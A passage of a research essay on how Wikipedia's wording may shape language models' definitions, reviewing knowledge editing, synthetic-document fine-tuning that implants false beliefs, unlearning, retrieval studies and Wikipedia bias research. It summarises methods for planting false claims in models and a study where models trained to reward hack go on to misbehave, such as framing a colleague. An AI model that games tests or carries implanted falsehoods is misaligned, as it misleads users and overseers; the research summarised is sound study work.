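| Prompting | 89.2% | 87.4% | 76.9% | 3.8% |

With definitions from a different category, fine-tuning reclassified 0.4% of instances and ROME 34.5%.

Fine-tuning's perfect score comes from a test that supplies the correct words so far and checks only the next token. A model can pass it and still fail to write the new definition on its own, because one early deviation can change the words that follow. GPT-4 judged 366 of the 452 freely written definitions closer to the new definition and 71 closer to the old one. Some answers in the study mixed the two. After an edit that should have redefined "beach volleyball player" as a candidate for an award or position, a model described someone with the potential to compete at beach volleyball.

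Fine-tuning therefore changed about four in five definitions but almost no classifications. The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/452, so Wang and colleagues seem to have tested one instance per concept. The 0.7% is a net change of three instances.

ROME's higher figure may reflect damage to the model's knowledge of the term rather than a better grasp of the new definition. ROME changes what the model retrieves at the words "military person", which also appear in the question about whether a given soldier is one, so damage alone could switch the answer from yes to no. A stronger test would ask whether jockeys now count as military people.

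Fine-tuning reclassified none of the instances in Mistral 7B but about a fifth in GPT-J, an older model. All the concepts were concrete and the swapped definitions were absurd, whereas editors who rewrite a contested lead usually change one element of the definition. Such a small change might be easier for a model to apply or harder for a researcher to detect.

Restoring the model after each edit matters because edits accumulate. Ma and colleagues made series of edits to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the models got worse at general tasks such as reasoning and summarising. They attribute this to the matrix's condition number:

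condition number = largest singular value / smallest singular value

The singular values measure how much the matrix stretches different inputs. When the ratio of the largest to the smallest is high, a small change to the matrix can greatly disturb the values for unrelated keys, and this ratio rose quickly as the number of edits grew. A researcher who edits fifty definitions in one model therefore can't tell whether a changed classification comes from a new definition or from general damage to the model.

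### Training on documents that assume the new claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning is closer to how an encyclopedia's text affects a model, because the model learns from ordinary prose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

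Slocum and colleagues first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim was true. Another model turned this description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents of about 500 tokens each, then revised them. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained the target model on the mixture to predict the next token, as in pretraining.

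Researchers often describe the result as a belief. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* cautions that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear beliefs that are easy to check. Slocum and colleagues accordingly tested several tendencies by asking direct questions, setting tasks that depended on the claim (such as writing code for a smart oven), and requesting estimates several steps removed from it (such as a bakery's maintenance budget).

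Models trained on the documents generally used the false claims in all these settings, except for some of the most implausible claims. Prompted models also applied the claims but often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same type as ROME, did poorly throughout, often implanting one part of a claim without the rest.

The document-trained models mostly stood by the claims they had been trained on when questioned. Telling a model that its recent training was false and that it should reason from first principles only slightly reduced its agreement with the claim. The models also kept asserting most of the claims through a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less robust. A model trained to treat gravity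 as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's training data ended. A probe can pick up signs of artificial text, so detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model treats it as false.

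### Many copies and many kinds of text

In one of these experiments, which is closely relevant to Wikipedia, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Models trained on these answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying the claim to related matters.

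Copies of a Wikipedia lead on many websites are even less varied than those paraphrases, so a model trained on them may learn to recite the definition without learning to apply it. News reports, textbooks and other Wikipedia articles that take the definition for granted would probably do more to change how the model classifies cases. If so, a model could recite the definition from Wikipedia's lead but apply the term according to the rest of its training data.

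Agreement with a false claim usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. A lead of 400 tokens would need 2,500 to 12,500 copies to reach that. These figures aren't a threshold for pretraining, because Slocum and colleagues were overwriting what a finished model had already learned, and a model may need far less text to learn a concept that is new to it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim explained around 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Rewording a lead should therefore have more effect when the model already assigns the new definition a relatively high probability.

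It made no difference whether the documents attributed their claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. These results give little support to the idea that a model favours a definition just because it comes from a respected source. They don't rule out that a model learns during pretraining to favour Wikipedia because it often agrees with other texts.

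### When a new claim doesn't carry over

Even when trained on varied documents, a model can recall a claim without using it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes models that gave the implanted information when asked but ignored it in later tasks. Making the documents resemble the task helped. For example, a general statement about European regulators' coding preferences might not affect how a model rewrites a program, but documents about rewriting that kind of program might.

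*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post, measured the spread of three claims with a probe that estimated how strongly a model represented statements as true. After Llama 3 8B was trained on the baking documents, the probe's average rose by 0.38 for the target claim but fell by 0.02 for 20 related statements. In a 3B model, the average for related statements rose by 0.27, but the average for unrelated ones shifted too. A claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location did spread in the 8B model, where the average for related statements rose by 0.16. These averages are rough because they cover so few statements. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) also found that training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on political questions further in meaning from the training text, though it still affected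 a test of gender bias.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to change how a model classified reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as framing a colleague for a crime. Using a prompt during training that describes reward hacking as acceptable largely prevents this wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether earlier training on documents could do the same.

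Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied that view in related tasks and maintained it in debate. Next, the researchers trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Its misbehaviour scores across four runs were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents. The documents had changed how the model described reward hacking, but later training still linked reward hacking to misconduct, perhaps more strongly than before.

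In another experiment, training on documents that tied reward hacking to particular ethical stances did have an effect, and models that learned to cheat adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training can add an association more reliably than override one. They studied one behaviour in one model, but the conclusion fits the other evidence. A Wikipedia lead might establish how a model classifies an obscure concept, while a new lead for a famous one might change the definition the model gives without changing its older associations.

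A newer technique would let researchers test many definitions with little compute. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, a special tag stated the false fact. The model learned to treat whatever was in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts that weren't in its training documents, it acted on the tagged fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9% before training.

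Models abandoned the tagged facts more easily when a user pushed back than they did facts implanted by separate training. But separate training also left models less able to tell real entities from invented ones. Researchers should check for this damage before attributing a changed answer to a new definition. The tagged method is useful for screening rival definitions, but each definition is still in the prompt, so the results don't show what a model would learn from a corpus.

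### Disclaimers in a separate sentence

The wording of a lead may matter as much as its position in an article. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents reporting six false claims, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document had long warnings before and after it that the story was false.

| How the model met the claims | Answers that treated them as true |
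|---|---|
| Before training | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on the same documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that denied the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims only) |

Putting warnings around every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't solve the problem. Labelling the claims as fiction failed too, in a smaller Qwen model. But the model mostly learned correctly from sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold."

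Commenters on LessWrong doubted that pretraining works this way, since models know that Harry Potter is fictional. An author replied that many other documents make that clear, and recalled an experiment in which half of the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence itself. Models trained on this mixture treated the more outlandish claims as false. A pretraining corpus usually contains such a mixture, so separate disclaimers probably have a weaker effect there.

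Still, a model could learn different things from two leads that readers would take to mean the same thing. One might say "X is the false claim that Y", which puts the claim and its rejection in the same sentence. Another might describe Y in detail and then add "Scholars reject this", and a model may fail to connect that separate sentence to Y.

### Removing Wikipedia from a model

A researcher can also try to remove a whole source instead of changing one definition. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama-2-7B with machine unlearning, which reverses training by adjusting the weights to make samples from the chosen source less probable. When the model's perplexity on other text rises, they train it normally on other sources until the perplexity comes back down. The process stops when the chosen text is as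 hard for the model to predict as a shuffled version of that text is for the original model.

Zhao and colleagues first removed Wikipedia's mathematics articles, then measured perplexity on articles from nine fields.

| Wikipedia articles on | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 | 403% |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 | 94% |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 | 42% |
| Biology | 5.66 | 6.97 | 23% |
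| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 | 21% |
| Psychology | 6.15 | 7.05 | 15% |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 | 12% |
| Law | 4.69 | 5.08 | 8% |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 | 2% |

The paper describes the last four fields as unaffected, but the model's performance in psychology and history dropped noticeably, almost as much as in economics. Unlearning one subject can therefore make a model worse at others that have little to do with it.

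They then unlearned 48 datasets, including all of Wikipedia, and ran 31 standard tests. Removing Wikipedia affected how the model handled long texts but had little effect on advanced mathematics. They suggest that Wikipedia also matters for work across languages. The sources with the broadest influence included books and the code-sharing site GitHub, but not Wikipedia. None of the tests measured how the model defined or classified contested concepts.

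The experiment also poorly approximates a model that was never trained on Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues unlearned only 2,000 samples from each source. The recovery training may then have restored some of what the unlearning removed, because it used web text that Cheng and colleagues showed contains copies of Wikipedia articles. The stopping rule, however, requires more than forgetting, because a model never trained on Wikipedia would still predict its sentences far better than shuffled text.

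Retraining a model from scratch without Wikipedia avoids these problems if the researcher also removes copies of Wikipedia from the web text. No study appears to have done this and then compared the retrained model's definitions of contested concepts with the original's. Even a large difference would show only the effect of the whole encyclopedia, not of one editorial decision.

### Testing one reworded lead

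The "Gaza genocide" article is a good case for separating recitation from classification. Its lead once said that Israel "has been accused" of genocide and later described the genocide as a fact. A researcher could start from a base model whose training data ended before the change and train several copies further. Every copy would get the same ordinary text, plus one of the following:

- the article with its old lead
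- the article with its new lead
- the article with the old lead paraphrased but unchanged in meaning
- the article with its new lead, plus varied documents that take the new definition for granted

The researcher would repeat this with one, ten, a hundred and a thousand exposures to the article, then ask three kinds of question.

| Question | If only the recited definition changed | If the classification changed too |
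|---|---|---|
| What is the Gaza genocide? | States the genocide as a fact | States the genocide as a fact |
| Which genocides have happened since 1990? | Leaves out Gaza or lists it as an accusation | Lists it without attribution |
| How does international law apply to the war in Gaza? | Treats genocide as an unsettled charge | Takes genocide as established |

ConceptEdit and the paraphrase experiment suggest that the new lead alone should affect the first answer sooner than the list or the legal answer. The varied documents should have more effect on those two. The old lead puts the attribution inside the claim, where a model is likely to learn it, but the new one leaves Israel's denial to a later paragraph, where it may do little to qualify the model's answer. This last prediction is less certain because a reported denial differs from a warning that a claim is false.

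Editing the definition with ROME could show whether changing what the model retrieves at the phrase also changes the list of genocides. This would be a useful addition to pretraining on the new lead but could not replace it, because ROME forces the change at a chosen place in the network, while pretraining may store the new lead elsewhere or not at all.

If the recited definition changed after ten exposures but the list stayed the same after a thousand, a study that tested only definitions would greatly overstate the effect of the rewording. Such a study could also miss a change, because a model might add Gaza to its list as a result of the varied documents and still give a carefully attributed definition.

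## Ruling out search, post-training and shared sources

An assistant can agree with Wikipedia without having learned from it. It may have looked up the article while answering, or its developer may have changed its wording in post-training. The assistant and Wikipedia's editors may both have picked up the wording from newspapers. The wording may even have come from a language model and entered Wikipedia later.

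### Looking the article up

Assistants differ greatly in how often they search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models with a search tool the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Half the prompts came from conversations in which ChatGPT had searched, so these rates are higher than in ordinary use. In the 171,264 conversations that users donated to the study, the four companies' assistants searched in 3% to 6% of exchanges, though the rate was rising.

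A developer's hidden instructions also affect how often a model searches. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini the search instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 of the prompts instead of 634. An assistant's answer about a contested concept can therefore change when its developer edits those instructions, even if its weights stay the same.

When assistants search, they often cite Wikipedia, but it supplies only a small share of their citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of citations. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. English Wikipedia supplied 4.39% of the references, or about one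 link for every three summaries, second to YouTube. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) reports that Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of 12 languages. Assistants may well cite Wikipedia more often when asked for a definition, but none of these studies measured that.

The figures may soon be out of date. Limy, a commercial vendor, reports that Wikipedia's share of OpenAI's citations fell from 5.32% to 0.29% within a year, with most of the drop between March and April 2026.

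Citations also leave out some of what an assistant reads. In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers that used search were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. The model may have already known some of those claims, so these figures could overstate uncredited use. Still, an answer without a link to Wikipedia could come from Wikipedia.

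If a search returns pages that disagree, the assistant has to choose among them. Schuster and colleagues studied this choice in 13 open models, using invented people, places and organisations so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The researchers measured how much naming the tables' sources changed the answer:

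source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, even if both copies came from the same user. When a single table was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the government's, so the shift came from the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition weakened its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

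None of the invented sources was an encyclopedia, so the experiment doesn't show where Wikipedia would rank. The effect of repetition is more relevant, because many websites copy Wikipedia. If a search returned Wikipedia's definition from three sites and a rival definition from one newspaper, the assistant might choose Wikipedia's only because it appeared more often. The effect is less certain in real searches, which return prose instead of tables and may filter out duplicates.

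The simplest test for retrieval is to repeat the prompts without a search tool, through the developer's API or by running an open model offline. If Wikipedia's wording disappears, it came from the search. When search can't be turned off, the researcher can ask about a topic whose Wikipedia introduction was rewritten after the developer last updated the model. If the answer uses distinctive wording from the new version, that wording almost certainly came from retrieval. The old wording is weaker evidence that the answer came from training, because the search may have returned an outdated copy.

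### Comparing a base model with its assistant

With search off, the wording could still come from post-training. A researcher can check this by giving the same sentences to a base model and to the assistant built from it. Researchers have made this comparison for political opinions, but apparently not for the names and definitions of contested concepts.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested several stages of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. The researchers asked each version whether it agreed with 239 policy statements, using 72 combinations of wording and instructions and sampling 30 answers to each. Across eight policy issues, the base model leaned the same way as the later versions, but generally less strongly. Its positions had a correlation of about 0.9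 with those in its pretraining data. The researchers suggest that pretraining had already set these leanings.

That correlation is weak evidence about any one source. It is based on eight issues, and the positions in the four pretraining corpora they studied had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other. A model would therefore match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

Other studies suggest that post-training plays a larger role. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed base and assistant versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale built from a survey of American voters. All three base models were near the centre, and the assistants were all close to strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that assistants were further left than their base models in three open model families.

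These results conflict less than they seem to, because a base model that answers a questionnaire haphazardly ends up in the centre whatever its training data contained. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, which reflects how it handles questionnaires rather than any political leaning. The most likely explanation is that pretraining produces a faint lean and post-training strengthens it.

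Post-training can also hide a model's default answer. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and assistant versions of three models on political questions. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version to 22.1% in the assistant version for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. An assistant may answer "scholars disagree" because of its developer's rules on neutrality, even if its base model would give Wikipedia's definition.

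For a contested concept, the researcher should compare the probabilities each model assigns to rival names or definitions in ordinary prose, which a base model handles well, rather than use questionnaires. The base model and its post-trained version should get exactly the same text, without chat formatting.

| Base model favours | Assistant favours | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's wording | Wikipedia's wording | Pretraining, on Wikipedia or on texts that agree with it |
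| Another wording | Wikipedia's wording | Post-training |
| Wikipedia's wording | Another wording, or none | Pretraining set a default that post-training replaced or hid |

Even the middle row doesn't rule out Wikipedia, because post-training examples may contain its text. With a model like OLMo 3, the researcher can find the training stage where the wording changed and search that stage's data for the article.

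### Sources that Wikipedia and the model share

Because editors follow reliable sources, Wikipedia should agree with the press and scholarship even if no model trains on it. The spelling of Kyiv shows how closely Wikipedia's usage can follow that of the press. Most of these dates come from Wikipedia's *Talk:Kyiv/sources*, a list editors compiled while debating the title. The Agence France-Presse date comes from the language blog Grammarphobia (2022).

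| Organisation | Adopted "Kyiv" | Distance from Wikipedia's move |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 13 February 2019 | 19 months before |
| Associated Press | 14 August 2019 | 13 months before |
| BBC | 14 October 2019 | 11 months before |
| The New York Times | 18 November 2019 | 10 months before |
| Reuters | 15 June 2020 | 3 months before |
| Wikipedia | 16 September 2020 | – |
| Agence France-Presse | January 2022 | about 16 months after |

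The outlets did not decide independently. In *Guidance*, Memmott (2019) told journalists at the American broadcaster NPR that the new spelling matched the one used by the Associated Press and the US Board on Geographic Names. The Associated Press, in *An update on AP style on Kyiv*, cited the Ukrainian government's preference and growing use by governments, international bodies and other media. One campaign or official decision can therefore reach a model through hundreds of newspapers as well as Wikipedia.

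The press had not switched completely, either. According to the editors' list, CNN used "Kiev" 251 times and "Kyiv" 32 times in the six months to July 2020. The Associated Press also kept the old spelling for some historical subjects.

Wikipedia's article was titled "Kiev" in both August 2019 and August 2020, but many large news organisations switched to "Kyiv" between those dates. A researcher could use this staggered timing to compare two models, one with training data ending in each of those months. If the later model writes "Kyiv" more often, Wikipedia's title can't be the reason. The size of the increase also suggests how much the use of "Kyiv" would have grown over the following year if Wikipedia had not renamed its article.

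Another approach is to look for wording that is rare outside Wikipedia. Most people who write about the leaked climate emails say "Climategate", so a model that uses "Climatic Research Unit email controversy" without being given the phrase probably got it from Wikipedia or a copy of it. To check that the phrase is rare elsewhere, the researcher searches an open corpus for it, excludes Wikipedia and its copies, and counts the remaining uses. A common name such as "Kyiv" can't pass this test, even if Wikipedia's decision to rename its "Kiev" article had a large effect on models.

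### Influence in the other direction

Some texts agree with Wikipedia because their writers copied it. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the articles in Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, carry a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia. But only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations links to Wikipedia or its sister sites. A model trained on Grokipedia can therefore learn Wikipedia's definitions from pages that rarely cite it.

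The test for shared sources can give the wrong answer if journalists took a name from Wikipedia. A researcher might find that newspapers used the name as often as Wikipedia did and wrongly conclude that Wikipedia added nothing. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to measure only the effect of Wikipedia's own text or also its effect through other writers. If they want to measure both, they can safely adjust for what newspapers wrote before Wikipedia's decision, but adjusting for what newspapers wrote afterwards could remove part of the effect.

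Language models also write some of Wikipedia. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much by tracking words, such as "crucial" and "additionally", whose frequency changes when GPT-4o-mini revises an article. They extended the 2018 to 2022 trend in the use of these words to 2025 and subtracted it from the observed use. The difference suggested that models had affected about 1% of the text in some subject areas. The estimate varied with the choice of words and articles, and the share may have grown since January 2025, when their data ends.

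One per cent is too little to explain a general likeness between models and Wikipedia, but a particular article's lead could still be machine-written. If the page history shows that an editor added the wording before chatbots became widely available in late 2022, it is very unlikely to have come from a chatbot. If the wording was added later, the researcher can test models whose training ended before the edit. If those models give the same definition, a match in newer models is weak evidence that the newer models learned it from Wikipedia.

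Machine-written text can also affect retrieval. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector on the cited pages they could read, and it classified about 16% as AI-generated. When they tested it, the detector missed nearly a third of articles from sites known for AI-generated text, so the true share may be higher. An assistant could cite a page that another model wrote from memory, and the page's agreement with Wikipedia would look like independent support.

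### Comparing models from before and after a decision

The tests above each address one explanation. A before-and-after comparison of renamed articles can address several at once if it includes matched articles whose titles did not change. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new training recipe or a general shift in the news, cancels out.

Articles whose rename requests ended in "no consensus" are a good source of matches for retitled articles, because they also have two rival names and editors who wanted the change. For each retitled article, the researcher looks for one of these on a similar subject, with a similar number of copies in the training data and similar use of both names in the press before the decision. The models should come from one family, and the researcher should test the base versions with search off.

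Suppose editors retitled 40 articles between August 2020 and August 2021, and the researcher finds a match for each. Three models trained on yearly snapshots give these invented results:

| Wikipedia snapshot | New name's share, retitled articles | New name's share, matched articles |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 20% | 23% |
| August 2020 | 25% | 25% |
| August 2021 | 50% | 40% |

For the matched articles, the "new name" is the one that editors proposed and did not adopt. The researcher then compares the two groups' changes in odds:

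effect of retitling = change in odds for retitled articles / change in odds for matched articles

Between 2020 and 2021, the odds of the new name tripled for the retitled articles, from 1:3 to 1:1, and doubled for the matched articles, from 1:3 to 2:3. Comparing the two keeps the researcher from crediting the whole change to Wikipedia, and gives an estimated effect of 3 / 2, or 1.5.

The factor of 1.5 is probably still too high, because editors tend to retitle an article when its new name is already gaining ground. The 2019 model makes it possible to check this. In the year before any article moved, the odds rose by a factor of 1.33 for the articles that editors would later retitle and by about 1.12 for the others, so the first group's factor was already about 1.2 times as large. If that gap had continued, retitling would account for a factor of only 1.5 / 1.2, or 1.25. Huang and colleagues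 subtract the earlier trend for the same reason.

Forty pairs may be too few to detect such an effect. If the logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.7, which includes a ratio of 1 (no effect). With 160 pairs, it would run from about 1.1 to 1.5.

Old copies of articles in the training data can make a real effect look small. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia can be years earlier than its newest snapshot, so the 2021 model may have trained mostly on the old titles. Suppose only a quarter of its copies of the retitled articles had the new title. If the logarithm of the odds rises in proportion to that share, an odds ratio of 1.25 would become 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, if every copy had the new title. This assumption is rough, but the calculation shows that a result near 1 could simply mean that few of the training copies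 had the new titles. The researcher should count the copies of each article and check whether the effect is larger where more of them had the new title. If it isn't, something other than Wikipedia may have caused the change.

Changes in usage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. In this example, the matched articles and the earlier trend together imply that the retitled articles' odds would have risen by a factor of 2 × 1.2, or 2.4, without the moves. But if several news agencies adopted the new names that year, and this alone would have tripled the odds, the moves had no effect. Subtracting the earlier trend doesn't correct for a change this sudden.

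To guard against this, the researcher can leave out names that a major outlet adopted, or that a big event made famous, between the two snapshots. For "Kyiv", that means using a later model whose data ends before Agence France-Presse switched in January 2022. News organisations that adopted "Kyiv" before Wikipedia did are still a problem, because each new month of training data contains more of their articles. Matching should therefore account for how many articles these organisations publish about each subject.

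A researcher can't average effects across decisions when studying only one, but can rank the renamed title against similar names that kept their titles. If "Kyiv" gained more than all of 19 well-matched names, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 20. The ranking would still not separate the effect of the title change from that of anything else that happened only to Kyiv. Only retraining with the old title restored could do that, and it would measure the effect in small experimental models, not in an assistant people already use.

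## Judging whether a default is neutral, and what developers can change

Even if a researcher traces a model's default to Wikipedia, whether that default is biased depends on what a neutral default would be. People who argue about bias often apply different standards of neutrality.

Wikipedia's standard for neutrality is due weight, which means representing views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Equal treatment is another standard, and it requires a model to describe rival parties in the same tone and attribute their claims equally often. A third standard, agreement with experts, requires the model to state what most specialists believe, whatever the press or the parties say.

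Bayer (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps*, gives an example of a conflict between standards. Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, is 97% male. The list matches the sources, because nearly all the winners were men, but it fails any test that expects equal coverage of men and women.

### Three standards for one title

The three standards also conflict over "Gaza genocide", the title that editors adopted in July 2024.

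| Standard | Title it favoured in July 2024 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion to reliable sources | "Gaza genocide", if scholarly work counts for more than news reports | Which sources count |
| Equal treatment | "Gaza genocide accusation" or "Gaza genocide question" | Who the parties are |
| Agreement with experts | Unclear: the poll of Middle East scholars that supporters cited was split | Which experts to ask, and how to count those who chose "akin to genocide" |

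In 2025, the International Association of Genocide Scholars found that Israel's actions in Gaza met the legal definition of genocide, which strengthened the case for the title "Gaza genocide" under the expert standard. The equal-treatment standard still favoured "accusation", because Israel denied the charge. A default can therefore become more neutral by one standard without any change to the model.

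Proportion is also hard to apply to a name. An article can give a minority view a fifth of its space, but it has only one title, so a name that 60% of sources use gets the whole title. A model can at least vary its wording from one answer to the next, so a researcher can compare how often it uses a name with how often each standard says it should:

gap = model's share for the name − share the standard calls for

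Suppose a model uses name A in 90% of its answers and name B in the rest, while 60% of reliable sources use A and 75% of experts prefer it.

| Standard | Share it calls for | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 50% | +40 points |
| Proportion to reliable sources | 60% | +30 points |
| Agreement with experts (follow the majority) | 100% | −10 points |

The same model uses name A too often by two standards and too rarely by the third. An audit that reports that a model is "biased" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the standard.

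### Studies of Wikipedia's slant

Some of the earliest evidence concerns names. In 2012, Greenstein and Zhu compared how often more than 20,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics used phrases that Democrats in Congress favoured, such as "estate tax", and phrases that Republicans favoured, such as "death tax". The Democratic phrases were more common, and the researchers got similar results in 2018. But "estate tax" is also the usual legal term, so Wikipedia may use it more often because its sources do.

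Greenstein and Zhu also found that their collection of articles, which grew to 70,000, became more neutral on average over time. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, revisions to existing articles contributed only slightly. Most of the change came from the addition of newer articles with less slant or the opposite slant. The average slant can therefore be near zero even when many articles are slanted. This matters for a model's default because the definition of one concept may depend mainly on one article.

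*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) measured tone instead. Rozado took 1,628 terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and institutions, from existing lists so that he could not choose cases to suit a conclusion. He had GPT-3.5 label a random sample of the terms' mentions in Wikipedia paragraphs as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), then compared the averages for the left and the right.

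Names on the right had more negative averages among American presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, governors, journalists and news organisations, and among Western prime ministers. There was no meaningful difference for British members of Parliament or American think tanks. Rozado calls the overall tendency "mild to moderate".

Bayer, writing in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, took Rozado's report seriously but raised several objections. Rozado did not compare GPT-3.5's labels with those of human raters, though he did check that words such as "prosperity" and "corruption" scored as expected. Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations were American, so the study partly measures an international encyclopedia against American politics. Party affiliation explains only some of the differences in scores. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the most negative average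 and Scott Morrison tied for the most positive, yet both led Australia's main centre-right party.

Bayer's most important objection is that Rozado treated equal sentiment as neutral, when Wikipedia aims to reflect reliable sources proportionately. If those sources cover one party more harshly, an encyclopedia that follows this policy will too. Conservatives can answer that editors decide which sources are reliable, so the policy may build in the slant it is supposed to prevent. Comparing each article's tone with that of its cited sources would test Bayer's explanation, but it would miss a slant in the choice of sources. To detect that, a researcher would also need a wider set of sources that Wikipedia's editors had not selected.

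The evidence on the direction of political bias is mixed. Bayer cites a study that found a small to medium bias against the centre-left in Wikipedia's coverage of members of parliament in Germany and France.

Rozado then looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's models. He trained a simple program on Wikipedia to produce word embeddings, lists of numbers that reflect which words appear near each other. For each political name, he measured how close its numbers were to those of positive and negative words, and repeated this with embeddings from OpenAI. The two sets of associations were mildly to moderately correlated. In City Journal, Rozado described the similarity as "slight" and the evidence as preliminary.

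He argues that Wikipedia probably influenced the models, because the articles came first and OpenAI had used Wikipedia to train earlier models. The timing rules out influence in the other direction but, as he acknowledges, not a shared cause. OpenAI's models and Wikipedia's editors both draw on newspapers. A third set of embeddings, trained on newspapers alone, would be a useful control. If those matched OpenAI's as closely as Wikipedia's did, the correlation would be no evidence of Wikipedia's influence. Closeness to positive words also reveals little about how a model defines a contested concept.

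### Who edits, and who organises

Wikipedia's editors are unrepresentative of its readers. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi, 2026) examined the most active editors of 80 English articles, half of them on controversial subjects. In 14.2% of the 800 editor-article pairs studied, the editor publicly identified as female. This probably understates women's share, since many editors do not state their gender. Among pairs where the editor's location was available, 67.9% involved editors in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. These figures suggest which disputes editors may fail to notice, but they do not measure slant.

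Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales rejected the idea that the site's editors must mirror the population for it to be neutral. He wrote in 2006 that they were probably slightly more liberal than Americans on average because they came from all over the world, and that averages hardly mattered on a site that does not decide by voting. His argument is strongest for articles with many editors, because an article with three regular editors depends much more on who they are.

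Organised editing exploits that weakness. It ranges from volunteers who add sourced material on a cause, as the animal-welfare editors do, to consultants who clean up a client's biography. The Croatian edition is a more extreme case. According to a 2021 assessment published by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, a group of administrators and editors effectively controlled that edition from at least 2011 to 2020. They distorted articles to favour Croatian nationalist views, including by playing down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and used their powers against editors who objected.

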